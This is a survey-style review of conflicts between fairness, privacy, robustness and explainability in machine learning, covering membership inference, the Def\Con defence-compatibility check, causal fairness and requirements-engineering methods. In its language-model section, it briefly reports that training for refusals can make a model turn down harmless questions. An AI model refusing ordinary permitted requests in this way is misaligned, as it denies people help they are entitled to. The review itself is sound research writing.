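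At the strictest fairness limit, the logistic model's gap in predicted high earners under attack shrank to 0.25 points, but its balanced accuracy fell to 59.0 percent. The ordinary model was more accurate under the same attack, so the fairness constraint had erased the entire gain from adversarial training.

### Fairness constraints and leakage

Fairness constraints can also weaken the privacy of the people they are meant to protect. In a membership inference attack, an outsider tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the model was trained only on patients with a certain illness, finding someone's record there reveals that they have had the illness.

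Suppose the bank's data includes only 20 people from a minority, and the model makes many mistakes about them. The bank now requires equal error rates. With so few examples, the model may be unable to learn a general pattern for the group, and the easiest way to meet the requirement is to memorise the 20 records. It then predicts those people's outcomes with more confidence than those of similar people outside the training data, and an attacker can look for that difference. Duddu and colleagues cite two studies that found membership inference more effective against models with fairness constraints. One of them, by Chang and Shokri, used equalized odds, and the effect may differ under demographic parity.

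An average can hide this kind of leak. If an attacker is correct for 52 percent of 980 majority records and 80 percent of 20 minority records, the overall success rate is under 53 percent, barely better than guessing. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) therefore adapts three membership inference attacks to measure each subgroup's risk separately, and applies them to five methods for improving fairness.

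The effect on privacy also depends on what the attacker wants to know. Demographic parity makes a model's outputs less informative about group membership, so attackers find it harder to infer someone's ethnic origin from them. According to Duddu and colleagues, this protection is provable, but another study found that attackers who know the fairness method and its settings can still infer a person's group. The same fairness programme could therefore make it easier to find out whether someone was in the data and harder to find out which group they belong to.

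### Overfitting and memorization as a common cause

Before Duddu, Szyller and Asokan published their survey, most researchers had studied these side effects one pair at a time. They proposed that two properties of trained models underlie the side effects. The first is overfitting, which they measure as the difference between a model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data. The second is memorization, which they measure for a single record as the probability that the model gets the record right when it is in the training data, minus the probability when it is not. If those probabilities are 0.95 and 0.40, the record's memorization score is 0.55. A model can memorize a few unusual records without overfitting overall.

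The paper then lists factors that influence the two properties, including the amount of data, the number of rare cases, the size of the model and how far records are from the decision boundary. To predict a side effect, a developer looks for a factor that both a defence and a risk depend on. If the defence changes that factor in the direction that increases the risk, it should make the risk worse. For example, fairness constraints move some records closer to the decision boundary, where they are easier targets for membership inference. When a defence changes several factors that have opposite effects on a risk, the developer has to judge which effect is larger.

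The study tested two previously untested predictions. The first was that fairness training would make it harder for an attacker to reconstruct a person's data from a model's output, because reconstruction is easier when outputs differ between groups. The researchers trained an income model on ten census attributes while a second network tried to guess each person's race and sex from its predictions. The income model learned to prevent this. The attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, as predicted, while the income model's accuracy fell from 84 to 78 percent. With 20 or 30 attributes, fairness training made no significant difference, since reconstruction was already difficult.

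The second prediction was that explanations would reveal the make-up of the training data. Here, an explanation is a list of numbers showing how much each attribute contributed to the model's prediction. The attacker used these lists to tell whether women made up 50 or 10 percent of the training data. With 15 attributes, the attacker was right 65 to 81 percent of the time, depending on how the model's owner computed the explanations. With 35 attributes, its accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 percent, where guessing would achieve 50 percent. Larger networks leaked more than smaller ones.

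Both predictions held, but two cases are a modest test, and the authors chose them partly because they already had the software. They also state that their framework establishes correlation, not causation. Causal models offer a different explanation, based on which influences each goal is supposed to block. A more serious limitation is that the guideline does not cover two of the best-documented conflicts between fairness and other requirements, the unfairness caused by differential privacy and by adversarial training. Its factor for rare cases counts rare classes, and the people in a rare class may not belong to a minority group.

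### Predicting whether two defences can be combined

Before combining two defences, developers need to know whether each will still work alongside the other. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, propose Def\Con, a quick check that requires no training runs. They compare it with a simple existing rule that treats two defences as compatible if and only if they act at different stages (before, during or after training).

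One defence can undo another even when the two act at different stages, as happens with watermarks. To prove ownership of a model, a developer can train it to give a particular wrong answer whenever an image contains a small white patch. If someone steals the model, the developer shows it an image with the patch and gets that answer. This hidden trigger is a backdoor, which is normally a security weakness. If the developer later applies a defence that removes backdoors, it also removes the watermark.

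Def\Con covers this case and one other source of conflict. For a defence followed by a second one, the developer works through these steps:

1. If both defences act at the same stage, check how much the second one changes. If it changes the whole model or dataset, it overrides the first and they conflict. If it changes only certain records or outputs, or nothing at all, they are compatible.
2. If they act at different stages, check whether the first defence relies on a weakness, such as a backdoor. If it does not, they are compatible.
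3. If it does, check whether the second defence removes that weakness. If so, they conflict, and otherwise they are compatible.

The authors first applied both methods to eight combinations with known results, five compatible and three conflicting. They scored each method by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the compatible combinations and its accuracy on the conflicting ones. Def\Con correctly classified four of the five compatible combinations and all three conflicting ones, for a score of 90 percent. The simple rule also correctly classified four compatible combinations but none of the conflicting ones, for a score of 40 percent.

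They then tested 30 new combinations on pictures of clothing and faces. They counted a pair as conflicting if either defence became less effective than it was alone, on either set of pictures. Def\Con correctly identified all 22 compatible pairs and five of the eight conflicts, for a score of 81 percent. One of the missed conflicts disappeared when the authors adjusted the defences' settings, which raised the score to 86 percent. The simple rule scored 36 percent and again missed every conflict. The new combinations are the fairer test because the authors had used earlier results to refine the method.

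In one of the two remaining errors, the developer identifies stolen copies by measuring how far records lie from the model's decision boundary. Fairness training made this method fail, probably because it moved the boundary. In the other, the authors applied adversarial training and then pruned the model, deleting some of its parameters to remove backdoors. Accuracy on altered clothing pictures dropped from 77 to 46 percent, and on altered face pictures from 37 percent to zero. The authors suspect that the deleted parameters also provided robustness. Def\Con's steps do not include checking whether the second defence relies on something the first has changed, or whether a second defence at a later stage removes parameters the first one needs.

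All five new conflicts that Def\Con detected involved a watermark followed by a defence against backdoors, so there is little evidence that it can detect other kinds. The evaluation also left out ten combinations in which both defences act during training. These include differential privacy with fairness constraints and adversarial training with fairness constraints, the pairs that would matter most to the bank. Def\Con classifies both as conflicts, and developers who want to combine them generally have to design a joint training method, as Rivas and Frank did. All 38 combinations in the main evaluation used classifiers. Def\Con also reports only whether defences conflict and does not estimate how much protection would be lost, which a developer needs to know to weigh the losses.

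### Remedies that help each other

Some remedies support each other. The survey by Duddu and colleagues cites evidence that adversarial training makes a model's gradients easier to interpret, which can improve explanations based on them. Explanations can help an auditor find discrimination by showing that a model relies on an attribute it should ignore, although the quality of explanations can differ between groups.

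Differential privacy may also protect against poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful records in the training data. Since DP-SGD limits how much any one record can change the model, planted records should have less effect. Several studies found this benefit, but a later one attributed it to particular choices of clipping and noise, so developers can't count on it at every setting. They could instead filter out suspicious records before training, but records from a minority can look unusual because there are few of them, and deleting them increases bias.

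Three defences can also work together. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan combined adversarial training with explanations, which leave the model unchanged, and a watermark, which alters only a small share of its answers. Neither addition therefore disturbs the effect of adversarial training. On clothing pictures, accuracy under attack was 79 percent, compared with 77 percent for adversarial training alone. A remedy that leaves the model's parameters unchanged is thus less likely to interfere with earlier remedies, though it can still cause other problems, such as explanations leaking information.

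### Side effects in language models

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers then post-train it on example answers and ratings to make it more helpful and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests and avoid stereotypes. These goals can conflict. Rewarding a model for doing what users ask may make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and rewarding refusals may make it turn down harmless questions, perhaps more often when they mention a minority.

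The order of training also matters. If developers post-train a model in separate rounds, each round can change parameters that an earlier one set. Def\Con would classify two such rounds as conflicting, because the second can override the first. Duddu and colleagues left language models to future work, so their accuracy figures do not show how often this happens in practice, but the figures do give developers a reason to repeat the earlier tests after every round.

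A more specific risk of training against stereotypes is that the model stops making legitimate distinctions between groups. Suppose developers reward a model for giving the same answer whichever group a question mentions. This is right when someone asks whether men or women make better engineers, but wrong when a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old ask about the shingles vaccine, which health services offer mainly to older people, or when someone asks which neighbourhoods American banks redlined. A model that ignored groups altogether would do well on a stereotype test despite answering the vaccine and redlining questions badly.

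Developers can detect the problem only if they test both questions where the group is irrelevant and questions where it matters. Suppose a model correctly ignores the group in 80 of 100 questions of the first kind and correctly takes it into account in 90 of 100 of the second. After training against stereotypes, the scores are 98 and 60. Developers who tested only the first kind would see an improvement of 18 points, although the total number of correct answers fell from 170 to 158.

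*Not All Minorities Are Equal* cites earlier reports that differential privacy can suppress the contribution of minorities in language models, as it does in classifiers. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan write in their survey that generative models, which produce text or images, can memorise records and repeat them word for word even when they overfit very little. Larger models and models trained on data with duplicates do this more. Good performance on new text is therefore no evidence that a language model will keep its training data private.

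## Using a causal model to separate acceptable from unacceptable influences

A fairness constraint usually acts on every difference between groups, whatever produced it. Suppose older patients return to hospital more often, partly because they are sicker and partly because their insurance pays for less care. Enforcing demographic parity tends to remove the effects of both causes from a model's predictions. In *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue that many conflicts between requirements arise this way. They propose building a causal model, which states which variables influence which others, and applying each requirement only to the influences that violate it.

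### Stability under different changes

Fairness requires a model's behaviour to stay stable when the protected attribute changes, robustness when the environment changes, and privacy when one person's training data changes. This stability is called invariance. Training for accuracy works against invariance because it rewards a model for using any signal that predicts the outcome in the training data.

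Requirements can conflict when a developer enforces stability for every input. Adding noise to all the inputs hides the patient's identity, but also the symptoms. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that a single requirement often needs no causal reasoning, since a developer can use statistics alone to equalise the proportion of people flagged in two groups. With several requirements, the developer has to know which relationships to suppress and which to keep, and cannot generally learn that from data alone.

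### Changing one path at a time

A causal model is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, usually with an equation for each variable. With the equations, an analyst can calculate what would have happened to a person if something had been different. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tax authority that predicts fraud from income. In its causal model, income equals 0.5 + 0.2N + U, where N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and U stands for everything else about the person that affects income. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so his U is 0.2. Had he been an immigrant, his income would have been 0.7. The fraud model is counterfactually fair to Bob if it makes the same prediction for both versions of him. An auditor who changed Bob's nationality but left his income at 0.9 would miss any discrimination that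 works through income.

Path-specific fairness forbids only the influences of the protected attribute that travel along chosen causal paths, whereas counterfactual fairness forbids all of them. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a college that sees each applicant's race and test score. In the paper's causal graph, race affects educational opportunities, which affect the score both through how well prepared the applicant is and directly, for instance through coaching for the test. The college might accept the influence through preparation and forbid the one through coaching.

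Suppose a college scores applicants on preparation, adds 10 points for coaching, and admits everyone above 65. An applicant with a preparation of 60 and no coaching scores 60, so the college rejects her. If she had belonged to the other group, she would have had coaching and a preparation of 75, for a score of 85. To test only the forbidden path, the analyst gives her the coaching but keeps her actual preparation. Her score becomes 70, so the forbidden path has changed her result. The formal criterion averages over comparable applicants and requires that the share the college admits stay the same after this partial change.

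The college cannot fix the problem by deleting the test score, because the score reflects both acceptable and unacceptable influences. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) suggests estimating the acceptable influence, which in this case is preparation, and using that estimate to make predictions.

### The readmission example

Binkyte and colleagues illustrate their proposal with 6,000 artificial patients from three hospitals. A model predicts which patients will return within 30 days of discharge. The protected attribute is age, divided into two groups. The authors classify the paths as follows.

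| Path | What it represents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Age → laboratory results → readmission | Clinical effects of age | Allowed |
| Age → insurance type → readmission | Insurance as a stand-in for age | Not allowed |
| Age → readmission | Direct influence of age | Not allowed |
| Hospital → readmission | Real differences in policy | Allowed |
| Hospital → measurement artefact | Traces of equipment or record-keeping, with no effect on readmission | To be ignored |

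A constraint that removes every difference between the age groups also removes the allowed effect of age through the laboratory value. In the equations behind the data, moving from one age group to the other raises the laboratory value by 0.8 on average, and each unit adds 1.5 to the patient's underlying risk score, so this path contributes 1.2. The direct path contributes only 0.2. Insurance type adds 1.5, but only for patients whose insurance would differ.

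The artefact averages 0, 1.5 and 3 at the three hospitals, and their policies change the risk score by 0.2, 0.8 and −0.3 respectively. Across the first two hospitals, a larger artefact goes with more readmissions. At the third, the artefact is largest but the policy effect is lowest. The robustness test leaves the third hospital out of the training data, so a model that had learned to rely on the artefact would go wrong there.

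They compared five methods:

| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Uses age, laboratory results, insurance type and artefact | Competitive accuracy, but worst fairness, robustness and privacy |
| Privacy noise | Adds random noise to all of these inputs | Better fairness, but lower accuracy and continued leakage of insurance type |
| Fairness penalty | Drops age and penalises a gap in average predictions between age groups | Strong fairness, but lower accuracy and explainability and no gain in robustness |
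| Partial causal method | Drops age, varies insurance type artificially and trains on six hospitals | Best robustness, otherwise second to the full causal method |
| Full causal method | Uses only laboratory results and the hospital's identity | Best accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability |

The fairness penalty nearly eliminated the model's use of insurance type. But it did not separate the path through insurance type from the one through laboratory results, so it weakened both, and the model relied more on the artefact. The privacy noise failed to protect insurance type because an attacker could still infer it from the laboratory results, which are related to age and therefore to insurance. The partial causal method trained the model not to depend on insurance by replacing each patient's insurance type with one drawn from the other age group while leaving the laboratory results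 unchanged. It also concentrated training on the hospitals where the model did worst.

The graph also shows where requirements agree. Insurance type is both the unfair stand-in for age and the information the attacker wants, so removing it helps both fairness and privacy. The noise and the fairness penalty each helped both to some extent, but a developer could not have predicted this without the graph.

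### How much the simulation proves

Binkyte and colleagues took all their results from one set of equations, which they chose to illustrate their point and did not vary. They also gave the full causal method the true graph. They acknowledge both limits, and that their measure of explainability favours the causal method by design. It is the share of variation in the predictions that comes from laboratory results and the hospital, which are the only inputs that method has. The fairness measure has a similar problem, because it records how much a prediction changes when insurance type changes, which is necessarily zero for a model that never sees insurance type.

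Other comparisons are also less informative than they look. The simulation measures privacy by whether an attacker can infer insurance type, but the invariance account defines it by the effect of one person's data on training. The authors expect formal differential privacy to protect better against attacks on training records. Age and insurance affect readmission in the simulation's equations, so leaving them out should make predictions less accurate. The full causal method probably performed best because it was the only one given the hospital's identity as an input.

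Deleting the forbidden variables does not block their influence completely, either. Laboratory results differ between the age groups, so in a model without age and insurance, the estimated effect of the laboratory results will include some of the effect of both. This remaining influence is probably small here, but the fairness measure cannot detect it.

Tests on real data are less favourable to causal selection of inputs. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested models for 16 prediction tasks, including hospital readmission, on populations they had not seen, such as another region or group. For readmission, Nastl and Hardt judged only 5 of 46 variables to be clear causes of the outcome. In all 16 tasks, models that used every variable predicted best in both the old and the new population, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, models restricted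 to clear causes did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone. The study did not measure fairness, so its results count against the claim that causal selection makes models more robust, but not against forbidding a causal path on moral grounds.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes such results to hidden factors that influence both the inputs and the outcome and differ from place to place. Variables that do not cause the outcome can then help a model predict it because they carry information about the hidden factors. This brings back the conflict between robustness and fairness. If insurance type reveals poverty, which the hospital does not record, using it would make the model more robust, but the fairness requirement excludes it.

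*CAFE* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It describes a system that uses an approximate causal graph to guide the construction of new input variables. On data from other US states and a later year, the system kept 91.4 to 95.2 percent of its original performance. A competing method based on correlations did worse than the unprocessed variables in two of the three tests. CAFE uses the graph as a preference instead of a filter, which may explain why it did better than the strict selections that Nastl and Hardt tested.

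Methods that learn stable relationships without a graph need data from enough different environments. Binkyte and colleagues cite a proof by Rosenfeld and colleagues that a leading method of this kind, invariant risk minimisation, can fail to find the best stable predictor when there are too few. If every training hospital shares the same hidden bias, such methods may also treat the bias as a stable relationship. Binkyte and colleagues therefore call for test data from many varied environments. They could easily generate four extra hospitals to train their partial causal method because they were using a simulation, but a bank with records from a single recession cannot do the same.

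### When the graph is unknown or disputed

Data often fit several causal graphs equally well. If A and C are related only through B, then A may cause B and B cause C, C may cause B and B cause A, or B may cause both. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) gives an example of two graphs that generate identical data but lead to different verdicts on fairness.

Algorithms that infer causal graphs from data can disagree. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three standard algorithms on the Adult census data. The first found a direct path from sex to income and several indirect ones. The second also found a direct path from sex, but none from race. The third found a definite path only from marital status. An auditor who used only the second graph might report that race has no effect on income, when the algorithm had just failed to find an effect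 in the available variables.

*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) found similar instability in the records of 299 heart failure patients. The estimated direct effect of gender on death was −6.9 percent with a medical expert's graph and +3.2 percent with an algorithm's graph. Neither figure differed reliably from zero, so the change of sign may be noise. The disagreement between the graphs is clearer, since the four algorithms found between 6 and 10 of the 27 links the expert drew. The expert's graph could also be wrong, since it relied on one person and published research.

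One option is to audit a model under many plausible causal graphs and report the range of results. Valério and colleagues generate these graphs by repeatedly resampling the data and rerunning the algorithm that infers a graph from it. In an artificial example, this produced 327 graphs. When they specified that the protected attribute comes before the other variables, the number fell to 109, and the average variance of one model's counterfactual scores fell from 0.0126 to 0.0006. This assumption is often safe, because a loan application, for example, cannot change anyone's ethnic origin. But when they instead ruled out any arrow from the protected attribute to one particular variable, the scores became even more stable and the measured discrimination fell. A narrow range shows that the graphs give similar results under the chosen assumptions, but those assumptions may be mistaken.

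Another option is to infer a less detailed graph. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) groups variables into clusters and infers only the arrows between clusters, which can be inferred more reliably from the data. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) uses multiple graphs to advise individuals, such as rejected loan applicants, by looking for an action that would work under every candidate graph. Zanna and colleagues propose attaching a "Causal Card" to each fairness claim to record the graphs considered, the known omissions, and whether the claim is stable, depends on particular assumptions or remains unresolved.

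### Whether race and sex can be causes

Some philosophers and statisticians object to the question itself. Nilforoshan and colleagues quote the statistician Paul Holland's slogan "no causation without manipulation". Nobody can change an applicant's race and leave everything else as it was, so it is unclear what the calculation describes. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) also reports the common reply that experimenters can change how a decision-maker perceives someone's race, as audit studies of hiring do by changing the name on an application. This works well for direct discrimination, but changing the name does not change the applicant's schooling or address, so it cannot test the paths that run through them.

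In *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of the supposed effects of sex in a causal graph are part of what sex is as a social status. An analyst who draws sex and these effects as separate variables assumes that one can be changed while the rest stay fixed. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, there is no separate "sex" whose influence the analyst could trace, and changing the supposed effects also changes the category itself.

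*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) offers a possible way around this with "backtracking" counterfactuals. The analyst asks what different background circumstances would have led to a person of another race or sex, then works out the other variables from those circumstances, rather than changing one variable directly in the graph. This avoids assuming that race or sex can change in isolation. However, it does not settle which features are part of race or sex and which are effects of them, a distinction that path-specific requirements depend on.

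### Who decides which paths are acceptable

The labels "allowed" and "not allowed" in the readmission example are the authors' judgments and could not have been derived from a graph. Even the path through laboratory results is open to dispute. If older patients have worse results partly because their insurance paid for fewer check-ups, the allowed path carries some of the same disadvantage as the forbidden one. Zanna and colleagues make this point about education, which one analyst may treat as a legitimate qualification and another as a sign of accumulated disadvantage. The dispute over redlining is similar, since the bank and its critics could agree on every arrow in the graph and still disagree about which ones should be allowed to affect a new applicant.

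Binkyte and colleagues accept that such disagreements are about values, but argue that a causal model makes them explicit. That is an advantage over a penalty that suppresses every group difference without requiring anyone to say which ones are wrong. Engineers can also use the model to test, for example, how much a risk score changes when only the influence through address changes.

Forbidding a causal path can still harm the people the ban is meant to protect. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that common causal definitions of fairness almost always lead to decision rules that are worse than an available alternative by every goal in a broad class. In their college example, an admissions policy that satisfies such a definition produces fewer graduates and a less diverse class than the college could achieve by pursuing those aims directly. One prominent definition requires the college to admit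 every applicant with the same probability, regardless of qualifications. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself for race to affect admission through test coaching could accept these losses, but would have to defend a rule that admits fewer students from the disadvantaged group.

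## Writing the requirements into one system model and finding contradictions

A bank may have chosen a fairness criterion and agreed which causal influences it accepts, but its engineers can act on those choices only if someone turns them into testable requirements. The engineers also need the requirements in one place to see where they contradict each other. They use a system model, a structured description that links a system's requirements, parts, data flows and tests. Many teams have little to put into one because they never wrote down their fairness requirements.

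### How little teams specify at the start

Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 people with experience of AI projects. Their recruitment messages did not mention fairness, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it. Three of the 26 described quantifying, formalising or documenting fairness concerns to turn them into requirements, and one used metrics to work out what the requirements should be. Ten reported no official documentation of fairness requirements. One interviewee initially thought a model was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80 percent.

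Ten interviewees described starting from the data. They noticed an imbalance, looked for a way to correct it and derived a requirement from that. A team that works this way can easily overlook problems its data does not show, such as the missing outcomes of applicants the bank turned down. The counts are approximate because the researchers sorted answers to open questions, and some interviewees may have used a metric without mentioning it.

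Published advice also focuses more on model training and bias mitigation than on requirements. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) analysed 65 non-academic articles, such as blog posts and reports. Of the passages on managing fairness requirements, 55 concerned model training and bias mitigation, and 14 concerned requirements and policy.

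### From an aim to a checkable requirement

*Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan system that must treat applicants "fairly regardless of their financial background". Nobody can test this requirement, because "fairly" could refer to approval rates or to errors, and "financial background" could include income, employment or address. Ramadan and colleagues propose that a fairness requirement state at least four things: whom it protects, which characteristics should not affect the decision, which attributes may affect it even if this disadvantages a protected group, and which notion of fairness applies. The third covers cases such as refusing blind applicants a driving test.

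An engineer who has to run the test also needs to know how large a difference is acceptable, when to measure it and who acts on the result. For the bank, "the system shall be fair" could become:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Decision | Flagging a mortgage application for review |
| Groups | Applicants of each ethnic origin that the bank records |
| Criterion | Equal false positive rates, where a false positive is a flagged applicant who would make every payment for two years |
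| Tolerance | At most two percentage points between any two groups |
| Data | The model may use income and existing debts, although these differ between groups, but not address. The test uses repayment records, including those of a random tenth of flagged applicants, to whom the bank lends whatever the reviewer thinks |
| Conditions | All applications in a calendar year. After any change to the model or threshold, a new test on past applications with known outcomes |
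| Owner | The head of lending, who must suspend flagging if the difference exceeds the tolerance |

The entry for data addresses missing outcomes, a problem that the short version does not show. The bank cannot calculate a false positive rate while it turns down most flagged applicants, because it does not know whether they would have repaid. Lending to a random sample of flagged applicants lets the bank estimate the rate, but some of those loans will not be repaid.

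The sample also limits how strict the tolerance can be. Suppose the false positive rate is about 10 percent. If the bank knew every outcome, it would need about 1,700 applicants in each group who would repay to measure the difference between the groups' rates to within two percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. If it learns the outcome for only a tenth of flagged applicants, it needs roughly 16,000 in each group. If a minority group has only 2,000 applicants a year who would repay, the bank would have to lend to many more of those it flags, accept a wider tolerance or combine several years of data. The bank is better off discovering this while drafting the requirement than after training the model.

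A project can also list fairness as a concern and then leave it out of the specification. *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) proposes combining a catalogue of 60 concerns in machine-learning projects with a set of structured requirements documents, and illustrates the idea with a hiring platform. The list of concerns includes fairness and bias, which it assigns to the data scientists who train the model. The sample entries for the requirements documents cover legal compliance, explainability, robustness and people's roles, but none sets a fairness requirement. The example is short and the framework has not yet been built, but a real project could lose a requirement in the same way.

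### Three kinds of system model

Well-worded requirements can still contradict each other. An engineer can compare five requirements by reading them, but not several hundred spread over many documents. Three kinds of model help with different parts of this problem.

| Kind of model | What it records | What it can expose | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal model | Aims, ways to achieve them, and which aims each way helps or hurts | A technique that serves one aim at the expense of another | The size of the effect, and who handles which data |
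| Process model | Tasks in order, who performs them, and which data they read or write | Incompatible rules for the same task or data | What happens inside a trained model |
| SysML-style model | Requirements, the parts that must meet them, and the tests that check them | Untested requirements, and requirements that a change could affect | Any conflict that nobody has entered as a link or an equation |

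*Managing Trade-offs in the Nested Iterative Cycles of Responsible AI* (Sothilingam, Pant and Yu, 2024) uses goal models for a system that predicts which patients are likely to die within 12 months, so that doctors can offer them advance care planning. Before training the predictive model, developers may condense many input variables into a few. Principal component analysis, a common technique for this, can represent some groups less accurately than others. In the goal model it therefore has a "help" link to reducing noise and a "hurt" link to balanced accuracy, which in turn affects fairness between groups. A privacy technique in another diagram also hurts balanced accuracy, so a developer can see that two unrelated choices harm the same goal.

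Ordinary goal models do not show when in development a choice takes effect. A decision made while preparing the data may cause problems only after deployment. Sothilingam and colleagues therefore add three elements: "sensors" for the values that inform a decision, "actuators" for the settings a developer can change, and loops for work that the team repeats until it meets a stopping condition. The help and hurt links are still the modeller's judgments. A team can use them to decide what to measure, but not to estimate the size of an effect, because a "hurt" link could stand for a loss of one percentage point or of twenty.

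SysML, the Systems Modeling Language, is a standard notation for describing whole systems. An engineer can use it to link a requirement to the part that must satisfy it and to the test that verifies it. In the bank's model, the false positive requirement and the privacy requirement would both link to the scoring model. When the security team retrains that model, an engineer can follow the links to find every test to repeat. This would have prevented the earlier failure with the three checklists.

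The French research programme Confiance.ai shows how much work a model of this kind takes. Awadid, Robert and Langlois (2024), in *MBSE to Support Engineering of Trustworthy AI-Based Critical Systems*, describe the programme's model, which uses the Arcadia engineering method and its software tool, Capella, instead of SysML. They considered tools that model only processes, but they also wanted to specify the programme's workbench, a collection of software for building and testing trustworthy AI. Their model therefore has four levels: the engineers' activities, the functions the workbench must provide to support them, the abstract resources that provide those functions, and the concrete resources that provide them. Capella could not represent all the relationships they needed, so the programme had an extension built for it.

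The worked example is robustness. An engineer starts from a diagram of the whole development cycle, opens the step for evaluating a trained model, and then opens the robustness process, which begins with tests on altered data. The engineer attempts a mathematical proof of robustness, which takes more resources, only if the test results are satisfactory. At the lowest level, each activity corresponds to a method or tool.

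As of 2024, the model did not yet cover every engineering step. The programme had tried out its methods separately, but not in sequence on one case. The work models how engineers should build AI systems in general, and its published example does not include fairness. It therefore supports the claim that a team can organise trustworthiness work in one model, but provides no evidence that doing so exposes conflicts with fairness.

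### Searching a process model for contradictions

The most fully worked-out method for finding such conflicts uses process models. Ramadan, Strüber and colleagues (2020), in *A Semi-Automated BPMN-based Framework for Detecting Conflicts*, built it on BPMN (Business Process Model and Notation), a widely used way of drawing who does what, in which order and with which data. Data minimisation means limiting what a system, or anyone using it, can find out about people. The method has four steps:

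1. Business analysts draw the process and annotate its tasks, messages and data with the requirements that apply to them.
2. Requirements engineers translate the stated requirements into patterns, which are small diagrams that software can look for in the process model. They can reuse patterns from earlier projects in the same field.
3. The software checks whether the annotated model matches every pattern. If it does not, the analysts correct the model or the engineers relax the pattern, and they repeat the check.
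4. The software searches the model for known contradictions. It reports definite conflicts as errors and possible conflicts as warnings.

The third step catches mistakes made when writing the requirements into the model. In the paper's healthcare example, a device in a patient's home must send measurements under a pseudonym, and the hospital must be able to hold the device accountable for sending them. These requirements are compatible because a pseudonym can be traced if necessary. If an analyst enters "fully anonymous" instead of "pseudonymous", the model contains a conflict that the original requirements did not, and without this step the team might start negotiating over it.

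The fourth step can find conflicts between requirements attached to different parts of the model. In the same example, a patient must be able to fill in an evaluation of the service anonymously, while a security requirement is that nobody who accesses the evaluation form can later deny having done so. The first requirement applies to a task and the second to a document. They conflict only because the task writes to the document, and that connection is easy to miss when the requirements are in two separate lists.

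Annotations must be specific for this to work. The fairness annotation names the people affected, the protected data and the "explanatory" data, which the task may use even though it is sensitive. It also states whether the requirement is individual or group fairness, and sets a threshold for proxies, which are permitted data so closely related to protected data that they can stand in for it.

### A catalogue of 143 patterns, three of them for fairness

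The authors went through the possible combinations of requirements and drew a pattern for each conflict they found.

| Requirements in conflict | Definite conflicts | Possible conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security, or two privacy requirements | 47 | 93 |
| Fairness and privacy | 1 | 1 |
| Two fairness requirements | 1 | 0 |

The number for fairness is small because the catalogue counts each place where a conflict can occur, and a fairness annotation can apply only to a task. Most of the other requirements can apply to tasks, messages or data. Anonymity and the requirement that people cannot deny their actions account for 16 patterns between them. The small number therefore does not mean that fairness rarely conflicts with other requirements.

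Ramadan and colleagues found no conflicts between fairness and security. They argue that security controls access to data, whereas fairness controls how a task uses the data it can access. This distinction doesn't seem enough to rule out conflicts. If a confidentiality rule prevents the bank's fairness auditor from reading ethnic origin, the auditor cannot compare the groups.

Of the 143 patterns, 94 produce only warnings. The technology used to enforce a requirement often determines whether a warning describes a real conflict. For example, access control can conflict with anonymity if it requires people to identify themselves, but some methods let people prove they have permission without revealing who they are. The catalogue omits specific technologies because including them would soon make it outdated, so someone has to investigate each warning.

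### The organ-transplant example

In the paper's main fairness example, a hospital system has a task called "Determine the beneficiary", which selects the patient who will receive a donated organ. The fairness requirement is that two patients who differ only in whether they have public or private insurance must have equal priority. The task may use age and medical history.

This task must not be able to detect whether the database of waiting patients contains a patient's age or insurance type. This privacy requirement applies to the link between the task and the database.

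The task needs age because it is one of the criteria for choosing a recipient. Insurance type must not influence the choice, but the task has to read it to check whether other data reveals it. For instance, if most engineers have private insurance, a rule that favours engineers also favours the privately insured.

Let P be the protected data in the fairness requirement, E the explanatory data, and U the data that must be undetectable. The software first looks for a task with a fairness requirement that reads from a data source through a link with an undetectability requirement. It then reports a conflict if

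(P ∪ E) ∩ U ≠ ∅

In words, it combines the protected and explanatory data into one set and checks whether any of it must also be undetectable. Here the calculation is:

({insurance type} ∪ {age, medical history}) ∩ {age, insurance type} = {age, insurance type}

The intersection is not empty, so the requirements conflict. If the privacy requirement had covered only patients' religion, the intersection would have been empty and the software would not have reported a conflict.

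The method leaves the solution to the people involved. The hospital could check for proxies in a separate, earlier task, so that the task that selects the patient no longer needs insurance type. The selection task would still need age, so the hospital would have to relax the privacy requirement or stop using age as a criterion.

After this change, the rule would still report an error for insurance type, because it requires any task with a fairness requirement to read the protected data itself. The bank would get the same error if it hid ethnic origin from its scoring model and gave that data only to an auditor. This design is reasonable, so an analyst would have to recognise the error as a false alarm or attach the fairness requirement to the audit.

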